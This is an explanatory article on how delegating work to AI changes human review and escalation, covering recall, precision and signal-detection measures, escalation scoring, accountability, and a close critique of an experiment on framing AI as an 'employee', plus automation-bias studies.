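# How delegating work to AI changes human review and escalation

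## What counts as review and as escalation, and how is each measured?

When an AI system drafts a contract, a job description or a budget for an organisation, a person with the right to approve it usually still reads the draft, changes what looks wrong and signs the result. Researchers call this human oversight, and some law now requires it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. A reviewer is anyone who checks work that another person or a machine produced and decides whether to approve it. People reviewed work this way long before AI, but AI may change how closely they look and how often they send the work on to somebody else. Finding out whether it does requires a way to measure both.

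### From draft to sign-off

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether managers review the same document differently when told that an "AI employee" wrote it. In the experiment's scenario, a generative AI system drafts a company's annual budget reports from earlier reports and the planning guidelines, and a finance manager must sign them off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one draft has 120 entries a reader could check and 20 of them are wrong, but the manager does not know how many errors there are. The errors include a total that does not add up, a software licence that appears twice, and a headcount figure from last year.

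The manager makes three choices. The first is how thoroughly to check, from skimming the summary to recomputing every total against the ledger. The second is what to correct, by either flagging each suspicious entry or letting it through. The third is whether to escalate, which means asking another person to look at the work before it becomes final.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Checking the budget is monitoring, while correcting or escalating it is intervention. Either can fail on its own. A manager without access to the current staff list cannot notice that the headcount figure is out of date, however long they study the budget. A manager who does notice may still let it pass because they lack the time or permission to act, or because it seems to be someone else's problem.

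Escalation occurs when a human reviewer asks another human to look at a case. It is easy to confuse with hand-over, in which an AI system passes a case to a human. Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary accounts-payable agent, Heath Ledger, that matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and schedules routine payments, but cannot release money until a human manager signs. The agent hands over a case when it finds an invoice without a purchase order number and routes it to the budget owner. The budget owner escalates the case if they are unsure after reading the memo and ask the financial controller to look as well. Gaube and colleagues use "handover" for a human taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, and they treat it as separate from detecting errors.

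The distinction matters because a hand-over happens only if the system, or some rule around it, detects a problem. If the system produces a wrong figure without any sign of trouble, only the reviewer can catch it before it reaches the final budget. A company that logs both events as "escalated" would also see its numbers jump after a software update that made the agent more cautious, even though its reviewers had not changed.

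### Scoring a review

To score the manager's review, Wiles and colleagues sort the entries by what the manager did with them. True positives (TP) are errors that the manager flagged, false negatives (FN) are errors that the manager missed, and false positives (FP) are correct entries that the manager flagged anyway. Three scores follow:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}$$

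Recall is the share of errors that the reviewer flags, and precision is the share of flags that mark real errors. If a budget has 20 wrong entries and a manager flags 10 entries, 7 of which are wrong, recall is 7/20, or 0.35, and precision is 7/10, or 0.70. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.47.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. The ordinary average of 0.35 and 0.70 is 0.525. A manager who flags one glaring error and nothing else might have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.05, which also average 0.525. F1 for that review is about 0.10, which seems fairer.

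F1 gives a misspelt heading the same weight as a double-counted million, and a missed error the same weight as a false flag, although a finance department would rarely do so. When a reviewer flags nothing, precision is undefined (zero divided by zero), and Wiles and colleagues record F1 as missing, so the average excludes that reviewer. Wiles and colleagues also pool the counts from all the documents a person reviews before computing the score (micro-averaging), which gives a document with many errors more influence than a clean one.

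### Skill and willingness to flag

A low recall has at least two possible causes. The reviewer may be bad at telling wrong entries from right ones, or may tell them apart perfectly well and flag only the near-certain cases. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI outputs. It needs one more quantity, the false-alarm rate *FA*, which is the share of correct entries that the reviewer flags. The hit rate *H* is just recall. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task, gives the standard formulas:

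$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is larger the better a reviewer separates errors from correct entries. The criterion, *c*, is larger the more evidence the reviewer wants before raising a flag. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make the result infinite, so analysts add one half to the count of flags and one to the total before dividing.)

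Here are three hypothetical reviewers of the same budget, which has 20 wrong and 100 correct entries. Reviewer A is the manager from the worked case.

| Reviewer | Flags | Right flags | Recall | Precision | F1 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| B | 31 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.48 | 0.21 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 1.20 |

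A catches half as many errors as B because A demands more evidence before flagging an entry; their sensitivity is practically the same. C flags exactly as often as A, with a similar criterion, but is much worse at picking the right entries. Training might help C but would probably do little for A, who needs a reason to flag more entries. Conversely, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two people with identical accuracy may be applying different evidence thresholds, and so making different kinds of mistake.

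Wanting more evidence is not always a fault, either. The threshold that maximises expected value, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets it out, is

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{error})} \cdot \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

where *V* stands for the value of passing a correct entry (*CR*) or catching an error (*H*), and *C* for the cost of a false alarm (*FA*) or a miss (*M*). The reviewer should flag an entry when its appearance is at least β* times as probable for an error as for a correct entry. With 100 correct entries and 20 errors the first fraction is 5. If the stakes on a wrong entry are five times those on a correct one, β* comes to 1. Give the manager a better drafter, one that gets only 5 entries of the 120 wrong, and the first fraction rises to 23 and β* to 4.6. A reviewer who flags less because the drafter errs less may be doing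 exactly the right thing.

Sensitivity as computed here mixes ability with effort, which matters a good deal for reviews of long documents. If B reads only half the budget, and the errors are spread evenly, B will catch about seven errors and raise eight or nine false flags. The measured *d′* then drops from about 1.5 to about 1.0, even though B is no less able. To tell skimming from inability, a researcher needs another measure, such as the time spent on each page.

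These measures all require knowing the correct answers. Experimenters know them because they plant the errors themselves. A finance department can estimate precision by following up each flag, but to measure recall it would also have to count the errors nobody noticed. In some tasks, the right answer is in dispute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers an AI system that selects job candidates, where the provider's standard of fairness is a set of minimum selection rates for minority groups. The paper asks whether the employer's reviewer is bound by that standard. When the standard can change, it is hard to show that an AI system led a reviewer away from the correct decision.

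Research on automation uses the term automation bias for one way a review can go wrong: the reviewer relies on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of searching for evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which covers errors of omission and commission. If the AI attaches a list of discrepancies that omits the budget's duplicated licence, and the manager never looks for the duplicate, the manager commits an omission error. Cutting a correct travel budget because the list wrongly marks it as inflated is a commission error.

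Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. When errors are rare, the threshold formula justifies some reduction in flagging, and the same reasoning applies to the effort spent checking. Calling a reviewer complacent therefore requires some knowledge of how often the system is wrong. Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed a single attention-based model for both.

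### Scoring an escalation

The simplest measure of escalation is the share of reviews in which the reviewer asks someone else to look at the work. This rate is nearly impossible to interpret on its own. If managers escalate more budgets after an AI takes over the drafting, they may have correctly recognised that they cannot judge the new drafts well, or they may be avoiding the work of review in a way that looks responsible.

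Survey respondents can request another review without consequence, so Wiles and colleagues asked the question a second time with tickets at stake. Participants who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than 50% of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Declining left their tickets unchanged. A participant who puts the chance of having caught fewer than half the errors at *p* expects to gain 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) tickets by escalating, which is positive only when *p* exceeds one half. Reviewer A, with a recall of 0.35, would gain three tickets by escalating, and reviewer B, with 0.70, would lose three.

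Calibrated escalation means escalating when one's own review was poor and not escalating when it was good. Wiles and colleagues measure it with Escalation Decision Alignment, which scores each decision 1 if it fits the quality of the review. For example, if 60 of 100 reviews are poor and 40 are good, and reviewers escalate 30 of the poor ones and 20 of the good ones, half of their decisions are right. Suppose they later escalate 70. If the 20 extra cases are all poor reviews, the share of right decisions rises to 70%, and the reviewers have become better judges of their own work. If the extra cases are all good reviews, the share falls to 30%, even though the escalation rate is the same.

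The measure helps distinguish reviewers who know their limits from those who escalate indiscriminately, but it can also reward poor review. A manager who barely glances at the budget, catches almost nothing and then escalates is scored as having made the "right" decision. Someone who escalates everything would be right 60% of the time in the example, because most of the reviews were poor. Alignment therefore has to be considered alongside recall. If alignment improves while recall holds steady, reviewers probably know their limits better, but if it improves because recall fell, they may only have replaced their own checking with a colleague's. The 50% threshold is also a convention. Reviewer B leaves six errors in the budget, and many finance directors would want a second review of that.

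### Who answers and who decides

Reviewers have a reason to check work partly because they are accountable for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. With the budget, the finance manager is the actor and the chief financial officer might be the forum. An AI system can generate an explanation of its figures on request, but it cannot face a consequence such as losing a bonus over them.

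Organisations can blur who is responsible for mistakes by how they describe an AI system. AI-employee framing presents it as a named member of staff with a role, while tool framing presents it as something the reviewer used. A manager may come to feel that a named AI colleague is responsible for mistakes in a budget, even though the company can discipline only humans. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for this gap between who managers feel is responsible and who can be held accountable. They measure felt responsibility by asking managers to divide 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

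A signature can also overstate how much its owner decided. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a subordinate learns which projects are good with probability *e*, and the superior, at a cost *g*(*E*) in time and effort, learns the same with probability *E*. An informed superior picks the project the superior likes best, worth *B*. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since overruling it blindly risks something worse, and can expect only a fraction α of *B*, where α reflects how far their interests agree. The superior's expected payoff is

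$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

If the superior is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, the subordinate effectively decides in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases without holding the right to. Rubber-stamping here reflects the superior's incentives, not laziness. The superior gains from extra effort only until its marginal cost equals *B*(1 − α*e*), which shrinks as the subordinate gets better informed and the two parties' interests converge. Overload and urgency also encourage rubber-stamping.

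The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly reserves the word "effective" for human involvement that has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", as opposed to a symbolic gesture. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

The model applies only partly to AI. Its subordinates have careers and private interests, and they work harder to find good projects when they expect to get their way, whereas a budget-drafting system has no such stake. The superior's side of the model applies well enough, because the finance manager also has to decide how much it is worth learning before signing. Wiles and colleagues apply this side of the model. The manager keeps formal authority as the final approver, but calling the drafter an employee may shift real authority towards the draft by making the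 manager more willing to rely on it and less willing to spend effort checking it.

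## Do managers review the same document differently when an AI is named as its author?

In Wiles and colleagues' January 2026 experiment, managers who were told that an AI employee had drafted a set of documents caught, on average, about as many errors as managers who were told that the drafts came from an AI tool. The newspapers reported a result from a minority of the sample, the managers whose firms already list AI agents on an organisational chart. These managers caught fewer errors and asked for a second reviewer more often when told that the drafts came from an AI employee. The evidence for this is suggestive, but much weaker than most of the coverage implied.

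### The task and the three stories

Wiles works at Boston University and the other three authors at the research institute of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They recruited managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance through an expert network, a company that connects researchers with professionals. All worked in the private sector and reviewed budgets, job descriptions or similar documents at least quarterly, so the task resembled part of their job. In a first session, 1,261 participants answered a survey about themselves and their firms, then checked a short document to establish a baseline score. About a week later, 857 returned for the main task. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

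Each manager received five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The documents were budgets for finance managers and job descriptions for HR managers. Managers could highlight, flag and comment. The order of the documents rotated so that each appeared equally often in each position.

Only the introduction differed between the three groups of finance managers. The first read that they had drafted the budgets with an AI tool they had recently started using. The second read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisational chart. The third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee with the same tenure and place on the chart.

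These introductions differ in more than the word "employee". The tool is new and the manager operated it, whereas ALEX-3 has been drafting for the team for half a year. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a system the team has used for months. The experiment cannot separate the effect of newness from the effect of employee status, although the comparison between ALEX-3 and Alex does hold length of service constant.

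The March 2026 draft of the paper dates the sessions to January 2025, which must be an error. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's entry in the American Economic Association's registry, lists the main task as running from 9 to 16 January 2026.

After the review, managers said whether they wanted someone else to look at the documents, first with no tickets at stake and then under the ticket rule, which rewarded escalating only if they had caught fewer than half the errors. In the tool group, 97% escalated with no tickets at stake and 46% did under the ticket rule. Managers in that group caught an average of only 41% of the errors, so most of them would probably have gained by escalating. Many managers either overestimated how well they had done or did not want to risk the tickets.

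### No difference on average

Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee framing had no statistically significant effect on F1, recall, precision or costly escalation. The estimated difference in recall from the tool group was −0.003 (standard error 0.020), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.04, narrow enough to rule out a large average decline. Costly escalation was an estimated 2 percentage points higher, but this estimate is less precise, with an interval from −6 to +11.

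Inattention may have hidden some of the effect. At the end of the session, about 76% of managers in the tool and human-employee groups correctly said who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% in the AI-employee group. The rest had missed or forgotten the only thing the experiment varied. Keeping them in the analysis, as Wiles and colleagues did, is the right way to preserve the random assignment, but it tends to shrink any difference between the groups.

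Many managers viewed the drafter differently when it was labeled human, but they reviewed its work about equally well. In the tool group, 42% recommended giving the drafter at least partial authority to make decisions, compared with 65% in the group told that the drafter was a human named Alex. Managers were also 8 points more willing to coach a human. F1 scores for their reviews differed by only 0.001 between the two groups.

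The AI-employee framing also did not significantly change most attitudes, including managers' interest in adopting AI, their willingness to learn about it and their worry about their jobs. The sample was unusually enthusiastic. About 90% of the tool group wanted to adopt AI tools, so there was little room for enthusiasm to rise. In contrast, some coverage, such as *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), reported that participants assigned an AI employee were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how employers would use it.

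In the March draft, the share of managers worried about job security differs by less than one percentage point between the AI-employee and tool groups. The question about trust comes from the earlier survey, where answers correlate with how a firm's leaders talk about AI. Managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate report less trust and more worry about their jobs, along with more optimism. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) also reports that managers were 13% more likely to feel uncertain about their professional identity when leaders framed AI as people. Leaders choose how to talk about AI, and those who call it a teammate may be planning to replace staff with it, so these correlations cannot show that the language caused the worry.

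### Firms that already have AI on the chart

In the survey, 31% of managers said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Wiles and colleagues expected the framing to matter mainly for managers whose companies list AI agents this way. They drew on institutional theory, which holds that formal structures make a category seem legitimate. A manager who has seen an AI agent on the chart may take the phrase "AI employee" literally, while it may sound like marketing at a firm that doesn't list them. Managers took the survey before the experiment, so the framing could not have influenced their answers about charts.

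To test this, they estimated the following regression, shown here in simplified form:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{AIemp} + \beta_2\,\text{Human} + \beta_3\,\text{Chart} + \beta_4\,(\text{AIemp} \times \text{Chart}) + \text{controls}$$

Here *y* is an outcome such as F1. *AIemp* and *Human* equal 1 for managers in those groups, and *Chart* equals 1 for managers whose firms list AI agents on a chart. The effect of the AI-employee framing is β₁ in firms without AI on the chart and β₁ + β₄ in firms with it, so the interaction coefficient β₄ is the difference between the two effects.

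| Outcome | Tool group, all firms | Change with AI employee, all firms | Tool group, AI on chart | Change with AI employee, AI on chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.003 | 0.37 | −0.071 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.026 | 0.70 | −0.077 |
| Costly escalation | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability, self (of 100) | 59 | −1.5 | 51 | −9.3 |
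| Accountability, AI system | 14 | +3.1 | 19 | +8.4 |
| Accountability, team | 21 | −2.6 | 21 | +2.8 |

When a draft was attributed to ALEX-3, managers in firms that list AI on their organizational chart scored about 0.07 lower on F1, escalated 22 percentage points more often when escalation was costly, and assigned themselves about nine fewer points of accountability. Most of those points went to the AI system. In other firms, the corresponding changes were +0.015 in F1 and −3 percentage points in escalation, and neither was statistically significant.

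Precision and recall both fell, which looks more like careless reading than caution. Caution would have raised the threshold for flagging, which would have lowered recall but raised precision. This is only suggestive, because the interaction for precision is not statistically significant and the draft has no measure of time or effort. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, described the result as a 16% reduction in "monitoring intensity", but the 16% is the fall in F1, a measure of the review's accuracy.

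Wiles and colleagues' abstract reports a 16% reduction in error catching, but that figure is the change in F1, 0.069, divided by 0.44. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell by 19%, or 0.071 from 0.37. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same 16% for the same subgroup, citing a July 2026 version of the paper subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*.

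Some accounts present an 18% drop in errors caught as a general finding, though it can describe only the managers with AI on the org chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of the authors' article in *Harvard Business Review*, cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and says they identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) also generalizes the 18%, along with the 44% rise in escalation. An 18% drop across all managers would lower recall by about 0.07, well outside the confidence interval of roughly ±0.04. The full experiment also had only 813 participants, not more than 1,200. HCAMag, Krass and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) all mention that the finding is restricted to the subgroup.

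### How much can the subgroup show?

If the 23% from the survey also holds among the 813 managers analysed, about 187 had AI on the chart, or roughly 60 in each group. Only 713 managers submitted scorable reviews, leaving about 55 per group for F1. With so few people, the estimates are imprecise. The interaction is −0.084 for F1 (95% confidence interval about −0.16 to −0.01) and +0.25 for costly escalation (0.08 to 0.42). The framing might have more than doubled the 16% decline or had almost no effect.

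Small samples also allow larger chance differences between the groups. In the AI-employee group, 47% of the managers analysed worked at firms with more than 1,000 employees, compared with 56% in each of the other groups. The regressions do not adjust for firm size, which is related to having AI on the chart.

Wiles and colleagues randomised how the document's author was described, but firms decided whether to put AI on their organisation charts. The firms that list AI are larger: 31% have more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others. Their managers are more likely to hear AI described as a teammate (51% against 24%) and to have a boss who encourages its use (71% against 53%), and fewer of them are executives. They are also more likely to say that their firm frames AI as a tool (76% against 56%), so many firms evidently use both descriptions. Any of these differences, or one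 that nobody measured, could explain why the framing mattered more in firms that list AI. The experiment supports the claim that the same description affected managers differently in the two kinds of firm, which is narrower than the MIT seminar abstract's conclusion that giving AI agents formal roles affects the quality of oversight.

Wiles and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the analysis with three other characteristics in place of the chart: whether the manager used AI daily, worked in the technology industry or worked at a firm with more than 1,000 employees. None reproduced the pattern. The interactions for F1 were +0.034, +0.010 and −0.010, all well within their margins of error. This makes it less likely that the chart result merely reflects firm size or enthusiasm about AI. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because they tested each characteristic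 in a separate regression that left out the chart. The draft has no such check for seniority or for whether leaders call AI a teammate, both of which differ considerably between the two kinds of firm.

The firm-size check also complicates the paper's explanation that managers review less carefully because they feel less responsible. In firms with up to 1,000 employees, the AI-employee framing moved 5.8 points of accountability away from the manager and 5.5 points towards the AI system, but F1 and escalation hardly changed. If the explanation is right, those managers should have caught fewer errors too.

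The draft reports 24 interactions between the AI-employee framing and the chart, on outcomes ranging from recall to willingness to coach. If none of the effects were real, about one would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Four pass: F1, recall, costly escalation and the measure of how well escalation matched performance. These results overlap, because recall is part of F1 and the last measure combines recall with escalation. The shifts in accountability pass only at the looser 10% level.

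A simple correction for multiple testing divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. The registry lists five broad outcomes, so the threshold becomes 1%. The coefficients and standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.004 for the rise in escalation, which passes, and about 0.03 for the fall in error detection (F1), which does not. Neither would pass a correction for all 24 interactions. The evidence for the rise in escalation is therefore stronger, although the fall in error detection got most of the attention.

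These numbers would be more convincing with evidence that the authors planned the comparison by organisational chart in advance, rather than choosing it after looking at several ways to divide the sample. Bedard's registry entry predates the main task by three days, lists error detection and escalation among the outcomes, and gives a planned analysis sample of about 790 managers, close to the final 813. The authors may well have planned the comparison, since they asked about charts before the experiment and had a theory about why charts would matter. But the public part of the entry does not mention charts, and the full analysis plan is available only on request.

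The regression probably makes the effects look somewhat larger than they were. Wiles and colleagues assumed that the human-employee framing would have the same effect in every firm, so to gain precision they left out a separate term for it in firms with AI on the org chart. The model therefore estimates normal behaviour in those firms from the tool and human groups together, and its comparison between an AI employee and an AI tool is partly a comparison between an AI employee and a human one.

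The published coefficients give a rough idea of how much this matters. For costly escalation, they imply a rate of 0.448 − 0.031 + 0.016 + 0.251, or about 68%, among managers who had AI on the chart and reviewed ALEX-3's work. The tool group in the same firms escalated 50% of the time, so the direct gap is about 18 points instead of 22. The same sum for F1 gives about 0.40 against 0.44, a fall of 0.04 instead of 0.07. These figures are approximate because the regressions also adjust for how Wiles and colleagues balanced the groups and, for F1, for each manager's baseline score. Someone with the data could quickly calculate the direct comparison, but the registry entry lists no public dataset.

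### An AI employee or just an employee?

Attributing a draft to an employee does not seem to be enough to change how managers review it. The human-employee group tested whether managers relax whenever a subordinate, human or AI, writes the draft. Pooled across all firms, its results are almost identical to the tool group's. The two groups differ by 0.001 in F1, 0.003 in recall and 1 point in costly escalation.

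In the pooled results, managers checked all three kinds of draft about equally well on average. These results do not support HCAMag's report that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny, or Krass's statement that managers were most careful when they thought a human had written the documents.

The claim may come from the estimates for firms with AI on the chart, where F1 is 0.05 higher for Alex's drafts than for the tool's. That estimate has the opposite pooling problem, because the regression lets the human effect vary between firms but assumes a single effect for ALEX-3 everywhere. The poor reviews of ALEX-3's work therefore lower the baseline for firms with AI on the chart, which makes the reviews of Alex's work look better by comparison. The same analysis puts escalation for Alex's drafts about 14 points below the tool group's. The text of the draft calls that difference "close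 to zero", which is true of the pooled estimate but not of this one.

Wiles and colleagues also say they can reject the idea that managers oversee AI employees and human employees in the same way. To test this, they rerun the regression with the human group as the reference instead of the tool group. Changing the reference group does not change the interaction between the AI-employee framing and the chart, so the rerun adds no evidence. The interactions are exactly the same as before, at −0.084 for F1, +0.251 for escalation and −9.839 for the manager's own accountability.

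A proper test would estimate a separate interaction between the human-employee framing and the chart, then compare it with the interaction for ALEX-3. The draft's conclusion might still hold. In firms with AI on the chart, escalation appears to be higher for ALEX-3 than for the tool and lower for Alex than for the tool, so the gap between ALEX-3 and Alex could be larger than the gap between ALEX-3 and the tool. But the draft does not report how uncertain the gap between ALEX-3 and Alex is, and that gap again depends on about 60 managers per group.

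### Were managers passing the buck?

The authors have criticised the extra escalation. Kropp told Rogelberg that it amounted to "passing the buck", which creates work for someone else in the organisation. Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". Insights@Questrom, a site run by Boston University's business school, lists "unnecessary escalation" among the findings.

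That description fits badly with one of the paper's results. If managers were escalating unnecessarily, Escalation Decision Alignment, the share of escalation decisions that fit the quality of the review, should have fallen, but it rose in firms with AI on the org chart (interaction +0.20, standard error 0.09). The coefficients imply that about 51% of decisions were right in the tool group and about 68% in the AI-employee group. By the experiment's standard, most of the additional requests for review came from managers who needed one.

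The 17-point improvement in alignment is weak evidence that the framing made managers better judges of their own work. Escalating counts as the right decision when a manager has caught fewer than half the errors. Most managers caught few, so escalating more often would improve their alignment even if they did it at random. Suppose 80% of managers caught fewer than half the errors, and escalation is random across all managers. If half of all managers escalate, half of the decisions are right. If 70% escalate, the share of right decisions is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. On that assumption, random escalation would produce about 12 of the 17 points, and the remaining five are well within the margin of error. The lower recall under the AI-employee framing would also have made escalation the right decision for more managers.

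Wiles and colleagues also measured alignment a second way, by comparing each manager's decision with the manager's own assessment of the review. This measure should also have risen if managers had become more aware of their limits. Its interaction is −0.07 (standard error 0.09), so there is no sign that the additional requests followed the managers' own doubts.

The tickets make managers' motives harder to infer, because asking for another review was also a bet on a low score. Managers who wanted to hand the work to a colleague and managers who expected a low score would both have answered yes. The free version of the question involved no bet, but nearly everyone answered yes to it regardless of who had written the documents, so it can't clarify their motives.

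## Why do people miss more errors in work done by a machine?

Reviewers may miss errors in a machine's work because they expect few and stop looking, or because checking takes more effort than it is worth to them. Psychologists have mostly studied the first explanation, and economists the second. Both can apply to the same reviewer. The distinction matters because accurate information about the machine should help in the first case but may do nothing in the second, where the reviewer already knows how often the machine is wrong.

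### The same wrong mark under two labels

It isn't settled that people miss more errors simply because a machine made them. Overall, the managers in Wiles and colleagues' study caught about as many errors in drafts credited to an AI tool as in drafts credited to a person. Teachers in Greece reacted differently. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers the same student work with a deliberately wrong mark, credited either to an AI system or to another teacher. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part. The suggested mark was always 5, which was too low in one version, where the student had answered four of five questions correctly and deserved an 8, and too high in the other, where the student had answered one correctly and deserved a 2.

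The teachers then set their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark, a distance they called the "grading fairness gap". The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reported that this gap was 22% larger when a harsh mark carried the AI label. For example, if teachers who saw a colleague's harsh mark ended up one point below the fair mark on average (an invented figure), those who saw the AI's would have ended up 1.22 points below it.

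The error was the same for both groups, so the AI label didn't make it rarer or harder to see. The label must have changed what teachers believed about the mark, or how responsible they felt for it. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou described the teachers as deferring to the AI, but the study's design can't distinguish deference from a feeling that the AI would take the blame.

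The difference in tasks may explain why the teachers reacted to the label and the managers didn't. The teachers started with a number on the page and decided how much to change it. The managers had to find the errors first, and a manager who never notices a duplicated licence never has to decide whether to trust whoever entered it.

### Steady machines and wandering attention

Research on attention to automation began in aviation, decades before generative AI. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

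The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed low or high throughout for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than participants with the alternating one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught these failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

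People could see the failures when they had no other work. When they also had to manage steering and fuel, they seem to have formed an opinion of the routine and then moved their attention to those tasks. A routine that kept changing gave them a reason to check it again. The delay of about 20 minutes fits this explanation, since an opinion takes time to form. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

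A finance manager with a full inbox is in some ways like the participants who had to fly the aircraft. But errors are harder to see in a budget than on an instrument panel, so a manager who would notice a failing engine at a glance may miss an outdated headcount.

### Following right and wrong suggestions

Recent experiments measure belief more directly by splitting the results according to whether the AI was right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to answer difficult questions, including some about logic puzzles, long reading passages and transcripts of possibly deceptive chatbots. Participants saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

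The 61% sounds like blind trust, but other figures from the experiment complicate this.

| Accuracy of participants | Without AI | With two AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model got right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Questions the model got wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The suggestions did not make people less accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, because people already got most of those questions wrong without them. The small rise in accuracy is within the range of chance. Xu and colleagues chose the questions on which the model was least confident, and the model got most of them wrong, so the rarity of errors can't explain why participants followed it.

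The signal detection measures introduced earlier suggest that people also miss errors because they can't recognize them, which is a different problem from not checking. If rejecting a suggestion counts as raising a flag, the hit rate is 39% and the false-alarm rate is 23%. This gives a sensitivity *d′* of about 0.46, lower than that of even the weakest of the three hypothetical budget reviewers. These participants were not experts, and they mostly could not tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

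People also seem to miss errors because they don't bother to check. When Xu and colleagues read through individual questions, they found that wrong suggestions did the most damage on subjective questions and tedious ones. For example, a careful person working alone can solve a deeply nested logical expression, but people given a ready answer are tempted to skip the work. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easy, for instance by pointing to a passage in a long story. People who seem to trust the machine too much may therefore partly be avoiding the effort of checking.

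*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how professional tutors and lay participants made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%, so professional knowledge helped only a little. People who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

In contrast, reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers check whether the case meets a set of requirements. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right, but they gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones. The list of requirements may have helped by showing reviewers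 where to look, which a budget does not do.

People may miss errors partly because they see the AI's judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether factual claims were true, with various kinds of help from an AI. Showing them the evidence the AI had gathered, but not its judgement, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims where the AI's judgement was correct. It did no harm where the AI was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). No other form of help in the experiment did both. This fits the idea that people stop searching once they have an answer.

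### How people learn from the errors they see

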